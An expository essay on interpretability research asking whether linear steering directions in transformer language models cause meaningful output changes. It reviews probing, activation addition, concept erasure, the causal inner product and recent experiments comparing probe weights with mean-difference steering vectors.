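# Do linear steering directions inside transformers produce meaningful changes in the output?

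## How a direction inside a transformer is supposed to change its output

Steering changes what a language model writes by editing its internal states while it runs, without rewriting the prompt or retraining the model. A program adds a fixed vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, to one of these states, and the model continues from the edited state. If the vector represents weddings, the text should turn to weddings. Researchers have made such vectors for sentiment, honesty, refusal and the language of a reply. Closely related methods detect a concept inside a model or delete it. Steering is attractive largely because it usually takes less data than retraining and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

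All of these methods assume that moving the model's activations in a straight line changes its output in a meaningful way. Whether it does depends on how the rest of the model processes the added vector.

### From a prompt to a probability

A transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, describes how it generates text in five steps. First, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each an ID number. In Braun's example, "cat" becomes 1777. Second, a lookup table turns the number into a vector, and the model adds information about the token's position to it. Third, the vector passes through a stack of layers. Fourth, a linear map and a function called softmax turn the resulting vector into a probability for every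 token in the vocabulary. Fifth, the program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Steering happens in the stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector after layer ten equals the starting vector plus everything the first ten layers added. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token after a given layer is the hidden state, or activation, written h. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that early steering work relied on, h has 1,600 coordinates. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add another vector to it, and every later layer will process the new total as it would have processed the original.

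In most current designs, each part of a layer first rescales h to a standard size, and the model rescales it again after the last layer. Because of this normalisation, doubling an added vector doesn't double its effect once that vector makes up most of the total.

To turn the final, rescaled hidden state into probabilities, the model holds an unembedding vector u(y) for every token y. The dot product h·u(y) is the token's logit, a raw score that can take any value. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their total:

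p(y) = exp(h·u(y)) / Σ exp(h·u(y′)), with the sum over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, since it cancels in the fraction. Only differences count, and for two tokens a and b

log [p(a) / p(b)] = h·(u(a) − u(b)).

Adding αv to h at this point changes that log-ratio by α v·(u(a) − u(b)), which is proportional to α. The probabilities do not change linearly with α, because all the tokens share one denominator.

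In a toy model with two tokens, "king" and "queen", the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final hidden state is (1.4, 0). The logits are 1.4 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.2. Adding 0.7 times the steering vector (−1, 1) changes the hidden state to (0.7, 0.7), so the logits are equal and each token has a probability of 0.5.

The usual measure of how far such a step has moved the output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an old distribution P and a new one Q it is

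KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. In the example, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.22, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree on every token. It measures the size of the change but not its meaning, so it would still be about 0.19 nats if the second token were "cabbage".

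### Four uses of a direction

Linear probing reads information from a network's hidden states without changing the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a small classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b) on the hidden states h of each layer. For a concept that is either present or absent, a probe reduces to one weight vector w and one offset b, and the logistic function turns the score w·h + b into an estimated probability that the concept is present. The original experiments used image classifiers. On one of them, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block, which is evidence that class information becomes easier for a linear function to pick up with depth. However, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021)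 notes that probing does not reveal whether a property affects the model's prediction at all.

Activation addition writes. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a steering vector v. While the model processes a user's prompt, the program replaces h with h + αv at that layer, where α sets the dose, and lets the remaining layers run. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A single pair of prompts makes for a noisy estimate. Later work mostly averages over many examples, and the result is the mean difference:

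v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it).

Representation engineering combines reading and control, the two parts into which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) divided the field when they named it in *Representation Engineering*. To read a concept such as honesty, they insert stimuli into a template and prompt the model to consider how much of the concept a passage contains. They then fit a linear model to the resulting hidden states to get a reading vector. To control the concept, they modify the hidden states, in the simplest case by adding a scaled control vector (h + αv). They reported that raising honesty this way increased accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unaided model. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, also treats reading and control as distinct steps, with control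 using the results of reading.

Concept erasure subtracts. With v̂ for a direction scaled to length one, the simplest version removes the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v̂) v̂.

*LEACE* (2023), named for least-squares concept erasure, works out the smallest edit that does the job:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average hidden state, W stretches the data until it varies equally in every direction ("whitening"), P picks out the whitened directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the stretching. Afterwards no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. The proof shows that this happens exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. Equal averages are sufficient because, for any convex loss, a linear predictor does no better on the real points than it would if each point were replaced by its class average, and identical averages contain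 no information about the class. LEACE therefore reduces the difference between class means to zero, and this difference is the same quantity that steering adds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened coordinates.

The same stored vector can therefore be used in several ways. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the example of a study of refusal in which Arditi and colleagues made two separate edits with a mean-difference vector. In one, they added the vector to the hidden states at its full length. In the other, they scaled it to length one and projected it out. Both edits worked, and Arditi and colleagues took both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues object that the vector's length affects only the first edit, so the two edits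 do not test quite the same claim.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The justification for steering is the linear representation hypothesis, a family of claims that concepts correspond to directions, or to flat subspaces, in hidden-state space. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on toy models popularized the phrase. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

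The idea that a direction can represent a concept predates transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of early neural language models, "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", as though the same offset represented gender across the vocabulary. How well this arithmetic worked depended on the analogies tested. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of one collection of analogies but under 30% of a larger one.

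In 2023 Nanda and colleagues probed a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello and found that the board state could be read linearly. Probes for "mine" and "yours" discs reached 99% accuracy, while probes for "black" and "white" discs reached only 62–75%. The lower result had looked like evidence against linearity, but it was due to the choice of labels. In the same year Marks and Tegmark reported a "truth direction". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, cites it as a case where one simple probe separates true statements from false ones across topics and datasets.

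Steering gave the most persuasive evidence because it changed the model's output. When Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text shifted towards the bridge. Both experiments used models that have since been superseded, and the researchers chose concepts that a reader could easily spot.

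*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect concepts to correspond to linear directions. It assumes that a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each next token. Some pairs of tokens, such as "king" and "queen", differ in only one concept. If the context vectors are held fixed, training has to make the difference between the two token vectors, u(queen) − u(king), point towards contexts that imply a woman and away from those that imply a man. This is a binary classification problem, and with the loss the paper uses, gradient descent is known to converge to the direction with the widest margin between the classes. The problem is the same for every pair that differs in that concept, so they all end up with the same direction. The argument covers only a simplified part of training, but the predictions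 the paper tested on LLaMA-2 supported it.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three meanings of "linear": the differences between paired words share a direction, a linear probe can measure a concept, and adding a vector can change that concept in the output. They connected the three using a specially chosen inner product and proved that an ideal steering vector, if one exists, makes its target concept more likely without changing the probability of unrelated concepts.

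Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantees in both papers apply only to the last layer, just before the unembedding. Experiments mostly find that steering works best at earlier layers, such as layer 15 of 28 in one broad study. The wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and practice as an open problem. They also object that no counterexample can refute the usual form of the hypothesis, which holds that *some* concepts are linear. They recommend that researchers always name the model, layer, concept and data, and say whether they are claiming that a concept is linearly readable or that the model uses it.

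### What counts as a meaningful change

Adding a steering vector to h nearly always changes the output, because almost any large enough addition does. Four tests distinguish meaningful changes from disturbances.

The target concept should become steadily stronger in the output as the steering strength α increases. In the ideal case described by Park and colleagues, every increase in α raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king". Braun lists this property as scalability and expects it to hold only up to some maximum strength. If a vector's effect rises, stalls and then reverses, it is hard to describe the vector as a control for any concept.

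Steering should leave unrelated predictions unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a linear concept and calls it causal selectivity. A step of any size must leave the probability of an unrelated attribute unchanged. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with the prompt "He is my". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "father" 0.5, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.4. A selective step from male to female produces 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A step that produces 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 triples the probability of "mother" and would pass a test that measured only that word, but it also causes an off-target change, because half of the probability that "father" lost goes to "friend".

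Turner and colleagues checked something like this for the wedding vector, on roughly 500,000 tokens of web text. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings, while those whose probability fell most had no common theme and showed smaller changes. This is encouraging, but averaging over many contexts can obscure large shifts in particular ones.

The steered output should also resemble what the model produces unsteered when a prompt calls for the concept. The crudest check is whether the text is still fluent. In Turner and colleagues' experiments on toxic text, steering the model OPT lowered its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. Both effects were much smaller on LLaMA-3. This test is the most debatable of the four, because part of the original hope for steering was to produce text that no prompt elicits, such as Turner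 and colleagues' example of prose that is both eloquent and mathematical. A vector that produced such text would fail the test despite doing what was hoped. The test is fair for everyday concepts like sentiment or gender, which have plenty of natural examples.

Finally, the effect should recur on new prompts. Braun calls this universality and illustrates it with word pairs whose differences all point the same way, from "actor" and "actress" to the German "Mann" and "Frau". Demonstrations are often weaker evidence of universality than they seem. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards a range of topics, relevance rose by 5–20% for every topic except art, but all the completions began from one generic prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect recurs on others.

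### Six premises

Park and colleagues, whose 2026 paper is sympathetic to the hypothesis, still call linear methods often brittle and usually no match for fine-tuning. One reason may be that "a direction is a concept" packs several claims together, any of which can fail while the others hold. A researcher who uses a probe purely as a thermometer needs almost none of them. One who trains a probe, adds its weight vector at a middle layer and expects the same result on every prompt needs all but the fifth. The premises are these:

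1. The direction that reads a concept also changes it. A probe's weights w and a steering vector v have the same number of coordinates, but the first comes from fitting a classifier and the second from subtracting averages. Adding w to h assumes that the two are interchangeable.

2. At the last layer, a straight step shifts probabilities selectively. The log-ratio of any two tokens responds in proportion to the step, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and the step touches every one whose unembedding vector is not at right angles to it.

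3. The layers in between pass the step on. A vector added halfway up goes through attention, feed-forward networks and repeated normalisation before it reaches the unembedding, and none of these is a linear operation.

4. A concept's values lie along a straight line. The picture is natural for "more positive" and "less positive". It is less obvious for the days of the week, where Sunday is next to Monday.

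5. Removing the direction removes the concept's influence. LEACE guarantees that a linear classifier can no longer find the concept. The later layers are not linear classifiers.

6. All of this holds across prompts, layers and architectures. Most demonstrations concern one vector, one layer and one or two models, whereas the hypothesis in its popular form concerns neural networks in general.

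## Whether the direction that detects a concept also changes it

Researchers who have already trained a probe often reuse its weights as a steering vector. This relies on the first of the six premises, which has problems that can be identified without running a model.

A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers, but a probe's entries are weights for computing a score, while a steering vector's entries are distances to move along each coordinate of h. We can ignore this difference as long as we keep the same coordinates.

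### What a change of coordinates does

Suppose h has two coordinates, and an engineer starts recording the first in units a tenth of the old size, as if switching from centimetres to millimetres. Every first coordinate becomes ten times larger. In matrix form h′ = Ah, where A has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), because the same step now covers ten times as many units. A probe with weights (1, 1) has to become (0.1, 1), or its scores would change. In general

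v becomes Av, and w becomes A⁻ᵀw,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. The scores stay the same because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h.

The two lists were identical before the change of units, but their cosine similarity is now only 0.2. Adding the probe's weights in the new units moves the hidden state by (0.1, 1), which is (0.01, 1) in the old units. The network still computes the same thing, but adding the probe's weights to the hidden state is now a different edit.

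Yao and colleagues prove that no useful rule can convert probes into displacements consistently under every change of coordinates. A consistent rule T would have to satisfy T(A⁻ᵀw) = A T(w) for every probe w and every invertible matrix A. In two or more dimensions, the only rule that does so returns zero for every probe.

In two dimensions, suppose the rule T assigns the probe w = (1, 0) the displacement T(w) = (x, y). A change of coordinates A leaves this probe unchanged when its first row is (1, 0) and its second row is any (a, b) with b nonzero. The displacement must then stay unchanged too, so A(x, y) = (x, ax + by) must equal (x, y) for all such a and b. Setting a = 0 and b = 2 gives y = 0, and setting a = 1 then gives x = 0. Every other nonzero probe becomes (1, 0) in some set of coordinates, so the rule assigns it zero displacement as well.

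An inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, converts a direction that detects a concept into one that can be added to an activation. This conversion holds only under coordinate changes that preserve lengths and angles, or just angles if the vector's length doesn't matter. Adding the detecting direction w directly to the activation h implicitly uses the ordinary dot product in whatever coordinates training produced.

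A practitioner could fairly object that nobody changes the coordinates of a trained model, and that its normalisation steps already measure length in the existing ones. Yao and colleagues respond with an example from attention. Multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix and the key weights by its transposed inverse leaves the model's function unchanged, so the angles between query vectors provide no information about that function. This freedom doesn't affect the residual stream, where most steering happens. The argument therefore doesn't rule out adding a probe to the residual stream, but it does mean that this can't be presumed to work and has to be justified, either by deriving a better inner product or by running the experiment.

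### The causal inner product

For a yes-or-no concept such as gender, Park, Choe and Veitch define two vectors. The measurement representation is the direction that differences such as u(queen) − u(king) share across word pairs. Its dot product with h tracks how strongly the context favours the female word. The intervention representation is their ideal steering vector, which does not change unrelated concepts.

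Two concepts are "unrelated" here, or causally separable, if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change to both languages at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unembedding vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The gender difference in both languages is (1, 0), which is the measurement representation. Adding it to h raises the log-ratios of "queen" to "king" and of "roi" to "king" by 1 each, so the output also shifts toward French. Adding the intervention representation, (1, −1), raises the gender log-ratio by the same amount without changing the language log-ratio.

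A causal inner product is one under which the measurement representations of causally separable concepts are at right angles. Park and colleagues proved that any such inner product converts a measurement representation into the matching intervention representation. Their estimate of the conversion is

v = Cov(u)⁻¹w,

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. For the four words above, the matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its inverse turns (1, 0) into (4, −4), which points along (1, −1) as it should.

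This doesn't contradict the result of Yao and colleagues, because the formula uses the covariance of the unembedding vectors as well as the probe. When the coordinates change, the unembedding vectors change too, and Cov(u)⁻¹ becomes A Cov(u)⁻¹Aᵀ. Multiplying that by the transformed probe, A⁻ᵀw, gives Av, which is how a displacement should transform.

The estimate assumes that all the word pairs for a concept share one direction, and that there are enough separable concepts to span the whole space, which means thousands of them in a modern model. It also assumes that the values of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary on two separable concepts are statistically independent. This is hard to believe of a real vocabulary, which is full of word fragments and rare strings and usually has far more English than French. Even together, these assumptions don't determine the relative scale of the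 concepts, so Park and colleagues picked the simplest choice. In their tests on LLaMA-2, the directions for most pairs of separable concepts were close to perpendicular under the estimated inner product.

Dual steering, a later method for the last layer, lets the conversion depend on the current output distribution. The pullback metric serves a similar purpose for earlier layers, which the causal inner product doesn't cover.

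### Why the best classifier points away from the mean difference

A trained probe has a further reason to differ from a steering vector, and it comes from statistics. Write Δμ for the mean difference, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, which records how widely the states of a single class scatter in each direction. A good probe gives the two class means very different scores and gives members of the same class similar ones. It should therefore maximise

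(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Substituting z = Σ^(1/2)w turns this into (z·Σ^(−1/2)Δμ)² / (z·z), which is largest when z points along Σ^(−1/2)Δμ. Undoing the substitution gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

This is the Fisher discriminant. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better.

In a two-dimensional example, the class means differ by (3, 1), and the variance within each class is 9 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The first coordinate holds most of the difference but is very noisy, so the discriminant, (3/9, 1/0.25) or about (0.33, 4), relies almost entirely on the second. The discriminant is 67 degrees from the mean difference. With Gaussian classes, it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the mean difference. This percentage is the AUROC, a standard measure of a classifier,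 and guessing would score 50%.

A steering step of about (0.10, 1.24) along the discriminant raises the probe's score as much as adding Δμ would. It gives an average negative state the score of an average positive one, but moves the first coordinate only 0.1 of the 3 units that separate the class averages. If the later layers rely on the first coordinate, the step will hardly affect them.

Multiplying the discriminant by Σ recovers (3, 1). Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about brain imaging, where researchers were reading a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. When the classes scatter equally in all directions, the two vectors already point the same way.

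Both formulas use only the hidden states and their labels, and nothing about later layers, so none of this establishes that Δμ is the better steering vector.

### Measuring both uses along one path

Earlier experiments compared a trained probe with the mean difference as two fixed alternatives, at some chosen strength. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole path of directions between them:

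w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length one.

Raising λ weakens the covariance correction, and a very large λ removes it, leaving Δμ. The λI term is also needed in practice because the estimated Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. They tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, as well as Δμ itself.

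The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly below the middle. The researchers derived a truthfulness direction from labelled TruthfulQA answers and a sentiment direction from 2,000 Yelp reviews. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

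A vector can score higher in such a comparison simply by disturbing the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same average KL divergence, measured on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. They kept this divergence small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, which is roughly a hundredth of the shift in the earlier "king" and "queen" example.

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing peaked near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, and fell to 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference (Δμ). Steering peaked closer to the mean difference, between 10τ and 316τ. In the most extreme case, Gemma's mean difference hardly detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.596), but adding it still changed the answers.

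Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the measurements at ten depths, with fewer values of λ. The steering optimum lay closer to Δμ than the probing optimum in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Their rule allowed some overlap between the two near-optimal ranges, but in 55 of the 59 there was none. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where the mean difference had no steering effect on truthfulness.

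A simple model accounts for most of this by assuming that the output responds only to the part of the step that lies along Δμ. The directions at λ = τ have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the KL budget allows steps along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, which doesn't make up the loss. The model predicts that the direction at τ should have 33% of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness in Qwen, and the measured effect was 25%. Across all the directions, predictions and measurements correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The model underestimated the effect for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so some of the movement at right angles to Δμ must have helped there.

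The exact best place to steer is much less stable than the split. In the main runs, the probe read different text from the steering prompt. For sentiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt used only its first 24 words and a closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker also ran a version with matched texts. In the table, 1.00 means as strong as the mean difference.

| Concept and model | Direction at τ, main texts | Direction at τ, matched texts | Best direction, main texts | Best direction, matched texts |
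|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The "best direction" columns are a fair test because Sadeghi and Becker chose the direction on one half of the held-out data and measured it on the other. With the main texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but with matched texts that gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Gemma's ratios on truthfulness are large because changing the prompt cut the mean difference's own effect from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, which makes the other directions look strong by comparison.

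For sentiment in the main runs, the best probe on the path (at 3τ in two of the models) steered about as well as the mean difference. A researcher who tried only that setting would have concluded that probes make good steering vectors.

Rotating h towards the direction, instead of adding the direction to h, moved the steering optimum again, to between 3τ and 32τ. The steering optimum was still on the mean-difference side of the probing optimum in the four cases where the rotation reached the KL budget. I put more weight on this difference between the two optima than on any particular λ. But the evidence for the difference comes from small steps and from changes in likelihood margins, which need not change the model's answer.

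### Carrying a direction into another model

An experiment can also test the coordinate argument. Two models store their hidden states in unrelated coordinates, so a probe and a displacement should need different translations between them. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map M from model A's states to model B's on 12,800 neutral texts, and a separate map N from B's states back to A's. A displacement δ in A becomes Mδ in B. To score B's states with a probe w from A, N first maps those states back to A, so the equivalent probe in B is Nᵀw.

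Probes and steering vectors both worked much worse when translated with the wrong rule. Probes translated into Gemma with the probe rule achieved 86 to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, compared with −10% to 17% for the displacement rule. Gemma's truthfulness vector steered LLaMA 62% as strongly as LLaMA's own vector when translated with the displacement rule, but slightly in the wrong direction when translated with the probe rule.

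When probes and mean-difference vectors were each mapped between models with the rule that suited them, the probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. The mean difference kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own vector, and it kept less than the probe did in 11 of 12 pairings of models and concepts. This is thin evidence that directions for detecting a concept transfer between models better than directions for changing it. The probes were scored by AUROC, which flattens near its maximum and so makes them look better, and on a scale without a maximum the count falls from 11 to 9. Nine of the 12 pairings were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than the neutral ones, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. The 12 pairings are also far from independent, because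 they involve only three models.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

Steering with the mean difference doesn't always work, even when a probe can detect the concept. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Liu sampled ten chains per question and labelled an incorrect chain "overthinking" if at least six of the ten had reached the right answer.

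A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points above the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common class. Its accuracy averaged over the two classes was 62.3%. Distinguishing overthinking from correct reasoning was easier, with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 configurations of linear steering on 1,273 test questions. The configurations included mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once, vectors from the end of the prompt, and subspaces of up to five directions. None reliably raised accuracy. A typical vector changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. A single run of this size could easily miss a small gain, so the evidence that steering did not help comes from all the runs taken together.

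The edits were strong enough to change the output. In the conditions where Liu compared full answers, steering changed 38 to 56% of them, and the same code also steered refusal. Adding the direction common to all the error types cut accuracy by 12.1 points. Projecting out the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas projecting out ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average.

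Liu explains this by entanglement: about 88% of the overthinking vector lies along a general direction between correct and incorrect reasoning, so steering with it also interferes with answering the question. The refusal vector has almost no component along that direction. This explanation may be right, but two concepts are too few to establish a rule, and Liu acknowledges that the direction might be necessary for correct reasoning.

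Another, more basic obstacle may be that a fixed vector pushes every prompt the same way, but the push needed to reach the right answer depends on the question. The correct option may be B on one question and D on the next. Refusal would avoid this problem because it is much the same output for every question.

Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on PopQA, a set of factual questions, fits this reading. They steered with the mean difference between questions for which the model had no correct answer in six attempts and questions for which it had at least one. On wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, steering raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction with the same KL divergence. But among errors where a correct answer had appeared in at least one attempt, steering corrected only 11, 3 and 3%, about the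 same as a random direction.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, had more success steering correctness itself. They trained probes on TruthfulQA in 11 models and reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Adding a probe's weight vector to the residual stream of Qwen2-7B shifted its rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points. TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions, so a general push away from familiar sayings might help with many of them at once, which it could not do for medical questions.

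The geometry may have helped too. Cho and colleagues found that, within a subspace of two to eight dimensions chosen using the labels, comparing distances to the two class averages came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. Correcting for covariance adds almost nothing in that subspace, so a probe and a mean difference should point in similar directions. Reusing a probe for steering is least risky when the two directions are similar.

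Liu also cites reports of the same gap elsewhere. In clinical triage, Basu and colleagues detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to use the signal. Researchers have also found the opposite case, a concept they can steer but not decode.

### What an accurate probe is evidence of

If a probe can be accurate without offering any control, its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that a linear probe would succeed on a sufficiently large network even if the network had learned nothing. A wide layer with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of them, some weighted sum will approximate almost any smooth quantity, and a linear probe is a way of finding that sum.

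Kutluozen and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with two hidden factors. A linear readout could decode both factors almost perfectly even from a random network about 100 units wide. To distinguish this network from a trained one, they reversed the regression and measured how much of the variation in the hidden states the two factors could predict. The factors predicted 99% of it in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the random network. The trained network's states lay on a flat sheet with the factors as its axes, while the random network's states lay on a curved surface that happened to allow a linear readout.

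Real networks fell in between. In DINOv3, a vision model, a probe using the hidden states explained 88% of the variation in object positions in synthetic scenes. The positions explained 18% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 2% for an untrained copy of the network. In larger versions of DINOv3, probes decoded positions more accurately, but the positions explained a smaller share of the variation in the hidden states.

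One objection is that this standard is too strict. A general-purpose model has to represent thousands of things, so we shouldn't expect a small set of factors to dominate its hidden states. Kutluozen and colleagues accept this and treat their ideal as one end of a scale. Steering also requires only that later layers respond to the direction, so the concept doesn't have to dominate. Even a direction along which hidden states naturally vary little could have a large effect on those layers.

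They experiment only on vision models and don't test steering. They predict that if a representation fails their tests, directions taken from it will steer well on familiar inputs but worse on new combinations, and nobody seems to have checked this in a language model. They do show that high probe accuracy can't count as evidence that training produced the structure until it has been compared with an untrained network's.

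### Whether the directions track answers

A probe can also detect a real property that its label misdescribes. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that directions for "correctness", "safety" and "bias" in question answering mostly track how likely the model is to give each answer. They group all the continuations that lead to the same answer into an "answer basin" and call the total probability of those continuations the basin's mass. A correct answer usually has more mass than a wrong one, so a direction that tracks mass will look like a direction for correctness.

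To separate correctness from probability, Yu and colleagues trained correctness probes on two selections of answer pairs, one where the model gave the correct answer far more probability than the wrong one, and one where it gave the correct answer far less. The labels and training objective were the same. They then used each probe to choose answers to the same new questions, and compared it with a baseline that picks the answer whose wording has the highest probability under the model. Across four models and three datasets, probes trained on the first selection beat the baseline in all twelve cases, while probes trained on the second did worse than the baseline in all twelve.

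Some probes were trained entirely on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which answer had more mass. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer 78% of the time, against 50% for the baseline.

The steering test used a fixed vector, the average difference between correct and wrong answers, on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The vector favoured whichever answer started out more likely, even when that answer was wrong, so it appears to have strengthened the model's existing preference. This pattern has so far appeared in one model on two datasets. If it holds generally, steering "towards correctness" will help mainly on questions where the model already favours the correct answer, and it could make confident mistakes worse.

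The subtitle of the paper, *We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts*, claims more than these experiments support. Training on pairs chosen for extreme differences in mass makes mass unusually easy for a probe to learn. The reversal shows that mass is a strong signal, but a weaker correctness signal could still exist beside it. A more direct test would train correctness probes on right and wrong answers of equal mass. Yu and colleagues show that right and wrong answers overlap more as the gap in mass shrinks, but they use a two-dimensional projection, which could hide a direction with little variation.

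The results of Cho and colleagues are also some evidence against the strong reading. On TruthfulQA's misconceptions, their probes far outperformed measures of confidence taken from the model's output. Probes they trained on proxies for the model's uncertainty failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Those measures aren't the same as answer mass, so the results don't refute the strong reading. The hypothesis also doesn't cover concepts such as gender or language, which don't depend on which answer to a question is most likely.

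### What a failed vector leaves open

Defenders of linear steering can reasonably reply to much of this that the failure of one direction doesn't show that no direction works. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and 29 configurations cover very little of that space. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the probe's direction had about a fifth of the mean difference's effect, so a researcher who tried only the probe would have badly underestimated how steerable the concept was. The causal inner product gives the reply some theoretical support, since it predicts that a raw probe will often need converting before it can steer.

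Liu doesn't claim that correction is impossible either. A small nonlinear module, trained on the same examples of correct and incorrect reasoning, raised accuracy by 2.8 points, fixing 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. This suggests the hidden states contained information useful for correction. It isn't evidence for linear steering, because the module computes a different edit for each state.

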